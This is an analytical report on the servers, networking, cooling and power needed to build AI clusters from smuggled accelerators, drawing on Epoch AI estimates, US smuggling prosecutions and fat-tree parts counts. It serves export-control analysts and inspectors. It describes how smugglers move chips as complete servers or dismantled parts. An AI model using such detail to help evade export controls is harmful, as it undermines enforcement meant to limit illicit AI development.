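# Networking, Servers and Power Equipment for AI Clusters Built from Smuggled Chips

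## What a training cluster needs besides its AI chips

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together, usually for weeks or months, to produce a single AI model. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's H100. They are also called AI chips or GPUs. Governments that want to limit another party's AI development have mostly targeted these chips. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad, to keep the best accelerators from China. Drafts of an international agreement on AI would restrict who may possess them.

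Some accelerators reach buyers who are barred from having them. To train a large model on them, a buyer also needs circuit boards, servers, switches, cables, power and cooling. A buyer that already has the chips might still be unable to build the cluster because it lacks one of these.

### Why one model occupies thousands of chips

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. For each batch of text or images, the cluster runs the batch through the model, measures the error, works out which way to move every weight to reduce the error (this set of corrections is the gradient), and updates the weights.

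One chip is not enough to train a leading AI model. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that 100,000 H100s could train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about four days. A single H100 would need about 1,100 years. They also estimated that the weights of a model that size, together with the running records that training keeps for each weight, can fill 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 135 of them to hold that much data.

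Engineers split the work of training across many chips, and every way of splitting it creates traffic between them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of the step, the groups add up their gradients so that every copy receives the same update, an operation called an all-reduce. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips, which then have to combine partial results several times within every layer. This traffic is the heaviest of the three and the most sensitive to delay. Many recent models also use expert parallelism, which places specialised sub-networks ("experts") on different chips. Each fragment of text has to be sent to the right experts, which creates traffic from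 every chip to every other.

Large training runs combine these methods, and their chips work in lockstep. A step may last a couple of seconds, and the next one cannot begin until the chips finish exchanging data. Meta (2026) notes that in its own clusters, the slowest single transfer holds back the whole job. In a cluster with a poor network, the chips sit idle for part of every step.

### From the chip outward

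An accelerator has stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, and these hold that chip's share of the model. An H100 can read its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Anyone who obtains a finished accelerator also gets this memory, so they don't need to buy it separately.

The package sits on a module, a small board that also holds the circuits that regulate its power. Some accelerators come as cards that fit a standard slot in an ordinary server. NVIDIA's strongest eight-chip systems instead use modules in the company's own SXM format, and an SXM module needs a board made for it.

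That board, called the baseboard, usually carries eight modules and connects them. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct link between accelerators, and NVSwitch is the switch chip that connects these links so that any accelerator on the board can exchange data with any other at full speed. Accelerators connected this way form a scale-up network. The HGX B300, a recent baseboard, also carries eight network adapters, which connect the machine to the rest of the cluster, according to NVIDIA's *Components*. In the H100 generation, the adapters are not on the baseboard, and a buyer has to find them separately.

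The baseboard goes into a host server, which has general-purpose processors, memory, drives and a management controller. For the HGX B300, NVIDIA asks for processors with at least 48 cores each, two terabytes of system memory, and another network card for storage and outside traffic. The host loads the training data, starts the programs and saves copies of the partly trained model, so that training does not have to start over after a breakdown. NVIDIA's own complete server of this type, the DGX B300, draws about 14.5 kilowatts.

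Eight-chip servers are mounted in racks that do little more than hold them and supply power. In NVIDIA's newer flagship design, the whole rack is a single machine. The GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, has 72 accelerators, 36 processors and 18 NVSwitch chips, with 5,184 copper cables joining the accelerators into one scale-up network, according to *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). It has no eight-module baseboard. In the current version, Vera Rubin, each board holds two accelerators and one processor, and each tray of the rack holds two boards. NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 accelerators, according to a Korean news report of 2 December, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

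The scale-out network connects separate servers or racks into a cluster. In these designs each accelerator has its own network adapter or an equivalent share of one. A cable connects the adapter to a switch, which forwards traffic between many ports. Copper cable works up to about three metres. Longer links generally need optical fibre, with a plug-in module called an optical transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. One switch has far too few ports for a large cluster, so builders connect switches in layers. A fat tree is a layered arrangement with enough switches and cables to give every server full bandwidth to every other. It gets very expensive as the cluster grows. Patel and Nishball found in 2024 that nobody built a complete one for the largest clusters. Builders instead made "islands" with full bandwidth inside each and less bandwidth between them, and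 arranged the training so that the lightest traffic travelled between islands.

The scale-out network can use InfiniBand, which NVIDIA dominates, or Ethernet, which many firms sell. Large clusters can run on Ethernet, so a covert buyer doesn't have to depend on one American company for its network as well as its chips. Elon Musk's company xAI used Ethernet to join the first 100,000 accelerators of its Colossus cluster in 2024, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet to enable the world's largest AI supercomputer*, although that Ethernet equipment was also NVIDIA's. Meta, which has clusters of hundreds of thousands of accelerators, wants Ethernet to be the standard and is publishing its own protocol for other manufacturers to adopt. A separate, slower front-end network, normally also Ethernet, connects the servers to storage and the outside world.

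Finally, the cluster needs a building with transformers, backup supply, pumps and chillers. Patel and Nishball put the demand of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts. Each chip draws 700 watts, the rest of the server draws about another 575 watts per chip, and storage, switches and transceivers add roughly a tenth. About half the electricity therefore goes to equipment other than the chips, even before cooling. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, adds 20 to 50 percent for cooling and other overhead. The cluster need not be in one building. Meta is spreading its one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster over several in one region (Meta 2026).

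### The gap between the two networks

The scale-up network is much faster than the scale-out network, but the quoted speeds tend to obscure this because manufacturers give network adapter speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s) and NVLink speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A byte is eight bits, so an 800 Gb/s adapter moves 100 GB/s. NVIDIA's headline figure for NVLink also adds both directions together, while the figure for an adapter covers one direction.

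For the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's main product before Vera Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 1,800 GB/s for NVLink and 800 Gb/s for the adapter. In gigabytes per second in each direction, NVLink runs at 900 and the adapter at 100. NVLink is therefore nine times as fast, though someone who ignored the units would think it only a bit more than twice as fast. NVIDIA's own comparison of its two latest generations lists "2 x 800 GB/s" for an adapter where it must mean gigabits, which overstates the speed by a factor of eight. An inspector reading an invoice or specification sheet should first check whether the "b" is lowercase, for bits, or uppercase, for bytes.

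| Generation | NVLink, per accelerator, each way | Network adapter, per accelerator, each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 450 GB/s | 400 Gb/s = 50 GB/s | 9 to 1 |
| Blackwell | 900 GB/s | 800 Gb/s = 100 GB/s | 9 to 1 |
| Rubin | 1,800 GB/s | 1,600 Gb/s = 200 GB/s | 9 to 1 |

With the fastest adapter available, the ratio has stayed at nine to one for three generations. Some Blackwell systems have 400 Gb/s adapters, which makes it eighteen to one. The fast network now connects more chips, from eight H100s joined through NVSwitch in a standard server to 72 accelerators in a rack.

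This is why engineers keep tensor parallelism inside the server or rack and send only the lighter exchanges over the scale-out network. It is also why the form in which accelerators arrive matters. Eight modules on a working baseboard already have their fast network, but eight loose accelerators (those traded without the server they were built for) don't, and an ordinary switch can't provide it.

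### How large the largest clusters are

Because clusters contain different chips, analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A newer chip counts for more than one. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that xAI's Colossus 2, the successor to its first site, had 1.11 million H100-equivalents in June 2026 from about 440,000 Blackwell chips, or about two and a half per chip.

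The site has grown since. These were the five largest by computing capacity in late November 2026, in Epoch AI's estimates:

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
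| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

All five sites are in the United States. The power figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80 percent of such estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Owners may also divide a data centre among many jobs and customers, so the table is better read as showing the most that one site could devote to one model.

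The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI, which now owns both Colossus sites, planned to add another 660,000 accelerators before the end of 2026, for a total of about 1.44 million chips (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

Chinese sites are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, all on Huawei's own chips, which is between five and six percent of Colossus 2. It also needs about two and a half times as much power for the same computing capacity, so a Chinese site's size in watts may make it seem more capable than it is. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that the developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese-made chips and switched on part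 of it. If its chips are about as efficient as those at Horinger, the whole gigawatt would power a little under half a million H100-equivalents.

What counts as a large cluster therefore changes over time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s set the record in September 2024 and would be about a fifteenth the size of Colossus 2 today, but it could still train a model like GPT-4 in less than a week. Whether an illicit cluster of that size counts as a serious breach depends on whether the controls are meant to keep a rival well behind the frontier or to keep anyone from training models above some fixed level of capability.

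### Three kinds of actor

Who is doing the building changes which parts are scarce. Three cases cover most of the ground.

China is the best supplied of the countries under US controls. Chinese companies make servers, switches, transceivers and power equipment, but not enough accelerators. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of NVIDIA's. Software is another reason Chinese developers want foreign chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. Smuggled accelerators therefore add to China's domestic supply, and Chinese products may substitute for many of the other parts.

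A state or firm with no domestic suppliers has to import everything, including the switches. But much of this is ordinary commercial equipment made by several companies in several countries, and sellers who refuse to sell it accelerators may have no legal reason to refuse it a chiller or a fibre cable. How easily it can get the equipment depends on how far export controls extend beyond the chips and whether any supplier country stays outside them.

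Building a cluster from smuggled chips is hardest for a country that is cheating on an international agreement that the main supplier countries enforce. If the United States and China both belong to the agreement and take it seriously, the cheating country can no longer easily get around American controls by buying Chinese switches and servers. Inspectors may be looking for the finished cluster, with its power lines and cooling plant, as well as for the shipments. If the cheating country is itself one of the suppliers, it could divert parts from its own factories without sending anything across a border, and customs records would be of little help in catching it.

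## In what form smuggled chips arrive

An assessment should start with the form in which smuggled chips arrive, because a count of chips doesn't show how much other hardware the buyer still needs. For example, a barred buyer who obtains 8,000 accelerators in 1,000 complete servers also gets the baseboards, host processors, memory and usually the network adapters. If the accelerators arrive as bare modules, the buyer still has to find 1,000 baseboards and 1,000 host servers to fit them.

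Public accounts tend not to make the form clear, because reporters and researchers count almost everything in chips. In the largest criminal case so far, the "smuggled chips" were servers that weigh well over 100 kilograms each. When US prosecutors announced the case, they gave the value of the servers but not the number of accelerators inside, which Epoch AI then estimated from the price.

### Five forms and what each leaves out

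Accelerators can arrive as plug-in cards, bare modules, populated baseboards, complete servers or full racks. Whatever the form, the buyer still needs scale-out switches, optics and cables to connect the machines, and power and cooling.

| Form | What comes with the accelerators | What else the buyer has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | The card's own power circuits | An ordinary server with enough slots and power, and network adapters |
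| Bare module | The module's own power circuits | A matching baseboard, a host server built for that board, and network adapters |
| Populated baseboard | Usually eight modules, already joined by NVLink and NVSwitch | A host server built for that board, and network adapters unless the board carries them |
| Complete server | Baseboard or card slots, processors, memory, drives and usually network adapters | Nothing more inside the machine, if the order included adapters |
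| Full rack | 72 accelerators in NVIDIA's current design, with processors, adapters, NVSwitch chips and the copper cables between them | Nothing more inside the rack, but a site that can power and cool it |

An accelerator's model sometimes indicates whether it shipped as a card or a module. NVIDIA sold the H100 and the A100, the generation before it, in both forms, so a report of "500 H100s" could describe either. It sells the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, as a module for eight-module systems and not as a plug-in card, so someone who reports a shipment of B200 cards has probably misread the paperwork or misidentified the goods.

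### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

The most detailed public estimate of the trade is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China at that time, and a little under half the capacity of a single site, Colossus 2, in November 2026. The estimate covers hardware that physically entered China and leaves out the computing capacity that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent abroad.

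Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways, by trying to count smuggled accelerators as they left the legitimate supply chain and as they reached users in China.

For the supply-side estimate, the researchers collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. They reduced the total to account for allegations that might be false and hardware that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected diversion. This gave a median of 530,000. The most important input is the share of diversion that is detected. The researchers assume about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 percent, a range that alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

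At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists who contacted dealers in 2024 found between 70 and 100. The researchers used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, and generally assumed that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000. The final figure is a weighted average of the two sets of simulated outcomes.

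Two earlier estimates are broadly similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together. The agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. Part of the gap between 452,000 and 660,000 arises because Epoch AI assumes that about half of what arrived in 2025 was Blackwell hardware, which counts for more H100-equivalents per chip.

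### How much of it moved as servers

Epoch AI lists twelve supply-side cases totaling about 157,000 accelerators, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for nearly all of that total. The shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures and add up to slightly less than 100 percent because the entries are rounded.

| Alleged case | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
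| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% | Complete servers |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% | Probably servers and racks |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | 1,776 | 1,776 | 0.6% | Baseboards |
| Nine smaller cases | 27,000 | 27,000 | 9% | Mostly unstated |

So at least half of the alleged volume moved as complete servers. The form of the missing Megaspeed hardware is inferred. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported hardware containing at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators, but NVIDIA could find only "servers and racks" equivalent to some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 listed in the table. If the missing hardware was of the same kind as what NVIDIA found, about 89 percent of the alleged volume consisted of complete machines.

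These are only the detected cases, and they may not be typical. An order worth hundreds of millions of dollars goes through a manufacturer's compliance department and leaves records, while a dealer with a suitcase of cards may leave none. But if the two large allegations are true in full, complete machines would make up about 38 percent of Epoch AI's median total even if every undetected accelerator came in loose.

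The idea that smuggled chips arrive loose fits the small dealers in China's resale market in 2024 much better than the bulk trade a year later. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found many dealers who moved dozens of chips a month, and the New York Times found one who described orders of 200 to 300 at a time. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60 A100s. Plug-in cards would suit trade on that scale. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of sales in about three months, and it named products from the server makers Supermicro, Dell and Asus. The most sought-after chip was the B200, which needs an eight-module board.

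### The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment mentions H100, H200 and B200 accelerators, as *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) notes.

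The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors have not said how much of it reached China over the two years, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $31,000 per accelerator. At that price, these shipments would have held about 16,000 accelerators in 2,000 eight-chip servers, or fewer if most contained the more expensive Blackwell chips. For the whole case, Epoch AI allows for between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth having reached China. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived both the manufacturer's auditors and government inspectors.

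Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun has therefore admitted to a conspiracy to export servers, but no court has tested the $2.5 billion figure. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

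On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. He too is a fugitive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the alleged diversion as partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed and that the company says its business is lawful.

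Messages in the indictment show that the alleged conspirators traded in servers. In July 2025 Liaw urged Shao to "quickly order 256 servers", as quoted in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). At eight accelerators per server, that order would contain 2,048 accelerators.

### Whether the two largest entries overlap

In April, before the new indictment, Epoch AI judged that Megaspeed and Company-1 were probably different firms because, according to press reports, Megaspeed bought directly from NVIDIA and from another server maker, Aivres. Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed was also the hidden buyer of Supermicro servers. If the Megaspeed and Company-1 entries include the same machines, the list counts them twice.

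The new indictment describes at least two large orders. Inquisitr reports that Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers in the name of a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. A financial newsletter's summary of the charges, *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), adds an order for 1,000 servers in the name of a Southeast Asian company. The customer for those servers was a Chinese conglomerate with alleged military ties.

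The Supermicro entry starts from the value of Company-1's purchases, while the Megaspeed entry is Megaspeed's own imports minus what NVIDIA later found at Megaspeed's sites. A server that Company-1 bought and sent to China would therefore be counted twice only if Megaspeed had also imported it under its own name. Secretly arranging the purchase would not be enough. Such an import is possible, but nothing in the public charges shows it. The servers ordered through the Japanese company may be missing from both entries, which would make the list too short.

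The overlap is therefore probably small. An order of 1,000 eight-chip servers, all with B200s, would come to about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or seven percent of the list's total. In the worst case, the whole Megaspeed entry duplicates the Supermicro one, and the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000, with Supermicro's servers making up 82 percent of it. The possible overlap justifies widening the lower end of Epoch AI's total a little, but in either case most of the alleged volume moved as complete machines.

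The Megaspeed figure is open to a larger doubt, because hardware that NVIDIA couldn't find at known sites may be in storage, at another site or in a third country. Epoch AI's own model allows for the possibility that none of it reached China.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the trade in baseboards

The best-documented exception to the pattern is Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation made public in December 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, admitting the core of the case. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty.

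Court papers examined by The Wire China show that Hsu was buying baseboards. He first bought 60 H100 boards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million, and they went to a buyer in Shenzhen. He then ordered 300 more for $55.6 million, carrying a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Both orders work out to eight accelerators per board and a little over $180,000 per board. US agents detained the first 32 boards of the second order in February 2025. The court papers don't indicate that Lenovo knew of the scheme.

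Hsu's agreement with Lenovo covered more than 7,000 accelerators. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of them, about a quarter, as having reached China, which would fill 222 boards.

A buyer of populated baseboards still needs host servers to put them in, and the firms around this scheme were well placed to obtain them. The Hong Kong logistics company behind the second order has links to a Shenzhen firm that advertises "one stop" logistics for data centres. Yuan was co-chief executive of the US subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre provider whose customers include Alibaba and Tencent. Companies in that business routinely handle host servers, so the choice of baseboards may mean only that the buyers expected to get the rest at home.

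Price can help an inspector who has an invoice but hasn't seen the goods tell bare boards from complete servers. The boards in this case cost about $180,000 each, while the complete servers in a separate order, placed about a year before Hsu's first purchase, averaged about $227,000. The difference is rough evidence at best, because prices change over time and vary with the model and the seller's margin, but an invoice for "GPU systems" at the price of a bare board is a reason to ask what the shipment contains.

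### Other orders, large and small

That separate order was for 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, at a price of about $170 million. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that the defendants placed it in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company and tried to order another 500 servers in April 2024. The seller and the chip maker asked about the buyer, and neither sale went through. The allegation is unproved and no servers were shipped, so the case adds nothing to the total, but it shows that would-be smugglers were already trying to buy complete servers by the hundred in 2023.

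The most recent large case also involves servers. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers containing US-made accelerators to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). At the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, that would be roughly 10,000 accelerators. The charge remains an allegation, and it came after Epoch AI's report, so the report's list does not include these servers.

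At the other end of the scale, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found Chinese universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and were part of multimillion-dollar contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of NVIDIA accelerators through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average. That is about the price of one eight-chip server or nine loose accelerators, so the average doesn't show whether the chips arrived in servers or loose. These findings come from procurement and trade records rather than criminal charges.

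Even if those shipments, worth $13.4 million, consisted entirely of accelerators at $30,000 each, they would contain fewer than 450. A university laboratory can do useful research with that many, but assembling a large training cluster would take hundreds of such purchases. C4ADS believes its figures understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents.

### DeepSeek and the dismantled servers

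One report describes servers that arrived in pieces, which don't fit neatly into any of the five forms. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six unnamed people who claim that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. They say that the chips first went to data centres in countries that may legally buy them, and that dealers then took the servers apart and brought the parts into China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the servers held eight chips each and that the dealers reassembled them in China.

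NVIDIA called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation, according to *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled NVIDIA chips*. Reuters later quoted an unnamed senior US official who believed DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, but the reported remark doesn't address how the hardware travelled. The claim about dismantled servers therefore rests on anonymous sources.

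If smugglers dismantle servers and ship the parts in separate crates, an inspector who opens a crate of bare modules could wrongly conclude that the buyer still has to find boards and hosts. Parts from a dismantled server should count as a complete server unless there is reason to think that some of them went elsewhere. Signs of earlier installation, or serial numbers that NVIDIA or a server maker can match to one machine, would help show whether the modules came from a dismantled server.

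Reassembled machines may also be less dependable. NVIDIA told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that building data centres from smuggled goods is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, thinks schemes the size of Operation Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply clusters of 100,000 accelerators or more, but could well supply research institutes or military users who need smaller ones, according to the same article.

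The Supermicro allegations involve much more computing power. Epoch AI estimates the total at 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest cluster in the world had in September 2024. But the servers allegedly went to customers in China through several brokers, and there is no public evidence that one buyer got them all.

### No mention of switches or optics

The Justice Department's accounts of the original Supermicro charges, Operation Gatekeeper and the Thai orders describe the goods as servers, GPUs or chips, and don't mention switches, optical transceivers or network cables. The buyers either already had networking equipment, bought it elsewhere or used the servers in small groups.

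The most likely reason for the omission is that the licence requirement prosecutors cite covers advanced accelerators and the servers that contain them, so they have little reason to list equipment the buyer could get without breaking that rule. Chinese firms also make switches and transceivers, and a purchase inside China would not appear in a US export case. The contracts that C4ADS found give this explanation limited support, since institutions were buying the restricted chips together with other goods or services.

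The absence of switches from these cases is therefore weak evidence that networking equipment has been easy to get in China, since customers who allegedly paid for billions of dollars' worth of servers presumably expected to be able to connect them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a country that makes no switches of its own, or to one secretly evading an agreement that China helps enforce. All the cases described here involve hardware bound for China, so there is no comparable record for either kind of buyer.

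## How many other parts a cluster of a given size needs

NVIDIA publishes designs for whole clusters, some with full parts lists. An analyst can use these to estimate how many switches, cables and transceivers a buyer of complete servers would still need for a cluster of a given size.

The examples from here on are a cluster of about 1,000 accelerators and one of 16,384. With H100s running as efficiently as Patel and Nishball assumed for a 100,000-chip cluster, the smaller cluster would take about 13 months to train GPT-4 and the larger one about 25 days.

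### A parts list for 1,016 accelerators

NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the equipment for 127 of the company's DGX B200 servers. Each server has eight Blackwell accelerators, for a total of 1,016.

Most of the networking equipment belongs to the compute network, the scale-out network that carries training traffic. It has 48 switches, 2,044 cables, and 2,044 transceivers, of which 1,536 are at the switches and 508 at the servers. The transceivers are two-port modules, so each carries two separate 400 Gb/s links.

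A separate storage network has 16 switches and more than 600 transceivers. Two slower Ethernet networks, one for general traffic and one for monitoring and controlling the machines, have eight switches each. These bring the total to 80 switches. The list also includes five management servers, four appliances that manage the InfiniBand networks, 38 racks and 108 power distribution units (heavy-duty power strips that feed the machines in a rack). It leaves out the storage machines, which the customer chooses.

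### Deriving the numbers from the fat tree

An analyst can calculate the parts needed for a cluster of any size. The switches in this design have 64 ports of 400 Gb/s each. Servers connect to a first layer of switches, called leaves. In a fat tree, each leaf uses 32 ports for servers and 32 for a second layer of switches, called the spine, so it can pass on everything its servers send. A spine switch has no layer above it, so it can use all 64 ports to connect to leaves.

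A cluster of 1,024 accelerators with one link each needs 1,024 ÷ 32 = 32 leaf switches. The leaf switches have 1,024 links going up, which fill 1,024 ÷ 64 = 16 spine switches. This gives the 48 switches on NVIDIA's list.

The cable count also adds up. The 1,016 accelerators need one cable each to a leaf, the leaves need 1,024 to the spine, and the management appliances need four, for a total of 2,044. The cluster has 127 servers rather than 128 because the appliances take four of the last eight leaf ports, leaving too few for another server. Every cable has two ends and every transceiver has two ports, so the cluster needs about as many transceivers as cables, or about two per accelerator.

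The number of ports on a spine switch limits the size of a two-layer network. A spine switch with 64 ports can connect to at most 64 leaves, and 64 leaves with 32 server ports each can connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 accelerators. A larger cluster needs a third layer of switches, called the core.

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, written for the older H200 servers, gives switch and cable counts for clusters of up to 16,384 accelerators. The largest has 512 leaf switches, 512 spine switches and 256 core switches. It needs as many spine switches as leaf switches because, at that size, each spine switch uses half its ports for links to the core. There are 16,384 cables between servers and leaves, and as many again between leaves and spine and between spine and core, for a total of 49,152. NVIDIA doesn't list the transceivers, but if they all had two ports, the cluster would need one per cable,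 with about 8,200 at the servers and 41,000 at the switches.

| Part | 1,016 accelerators | 16,384 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-accelerator servers | 127 | 2,048 |
| Compute-network switches | 48 | 1,280 |
| Compute-network cables | 2,044 | 49,152 |
| Two-port transceivers | 2,044 | about 49,000 (calculated) |
| Transceivers per accelerator | 2 | 3 |
| Racks | 38 | about 610 (scaled up) |
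| Power distribution units | 108 | about 1,740 (scaled up) |

A cluster with 16 times as many accelerators needs 24 times as many cables and transceivers and 27 times as many switches. The figures for racks and power distribution units are rougher because they assume the same number per server as in the smaller cluster.

If each accelerator has one link, a full-bandwidth fat tree with L layers of R-port switches needs L cables and (2L − 1)/R switches per accelerator. With 64-port switches, two layers need one switch for every 21 accelerators, and three layers need one for every 13. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026) puts the limit for three layers at 65,536 endpoints. A fourth layer would require 50 percent more cables between switches and 40 percent more switches per accelerator.

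### How newer designs change the count

Both examples give each accelerator one 400 Gb/s link. NVIDIA's B300 servers have 800 Gb/s per accelerator, and the Ethernet version splits this into two 400 Gb/s links to two separate networks, or planes. If a cable or switch in one plane fails, the accelerator can keep communicating at half speed through the other, so the training job doesn't crash.

For 1,024 accelerators, NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture* lists 48 switches, the same number as for the B200 cluster. But it lists 4,096 cables and 4,096 transceivers, four of each per accelerator. An analyst who applied the B200 ratio to a shipment of 4,096 transceivers would conclude that the buyer had about 2,000 accelerators, twice the true number.

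The second plane also lets a cluster grow larger before it needs a third layer. Each switch in this design can act as a 128-port switch at 400 Gb/s, and a two-layer network of those can take 128 × 64 = 8,192 server links. Each accelerator uses only one link in each plane, so the cluster can have 8,192 accelerators. If both links went into a single network, the limit would be 4,096, which is why NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* says the two planes double the number of servers that two layers can connect. A cluster of 16,384 accelerators would still need a third layer. By the same arithmetic, it would have 1,280 switches, as before, but about 98,000 cables and as many transceivers, or six of each per accelerator.

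Switches with more ports reduce the number of switches needed. NVIDIA's *Major Components* for the InfiniBand version of the B300 design lists 100 switches for 4,608 accelerators. The cable counts imply that each switch has 144 ports, so two layers can connect at most 144 × 72 = 10,368 accelerators. This version needs about two and a half transceivers per accelerator, because each accelerator has its own transceiver at the server end. NVIDIA's newest design for eight-accelerator servers, which uses Rubin chips, needs slightly fewer switches per accelerator. Its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for Rubin lists 24 switches for 1,152 accelerators and 192 for 9,216, still in two layers.

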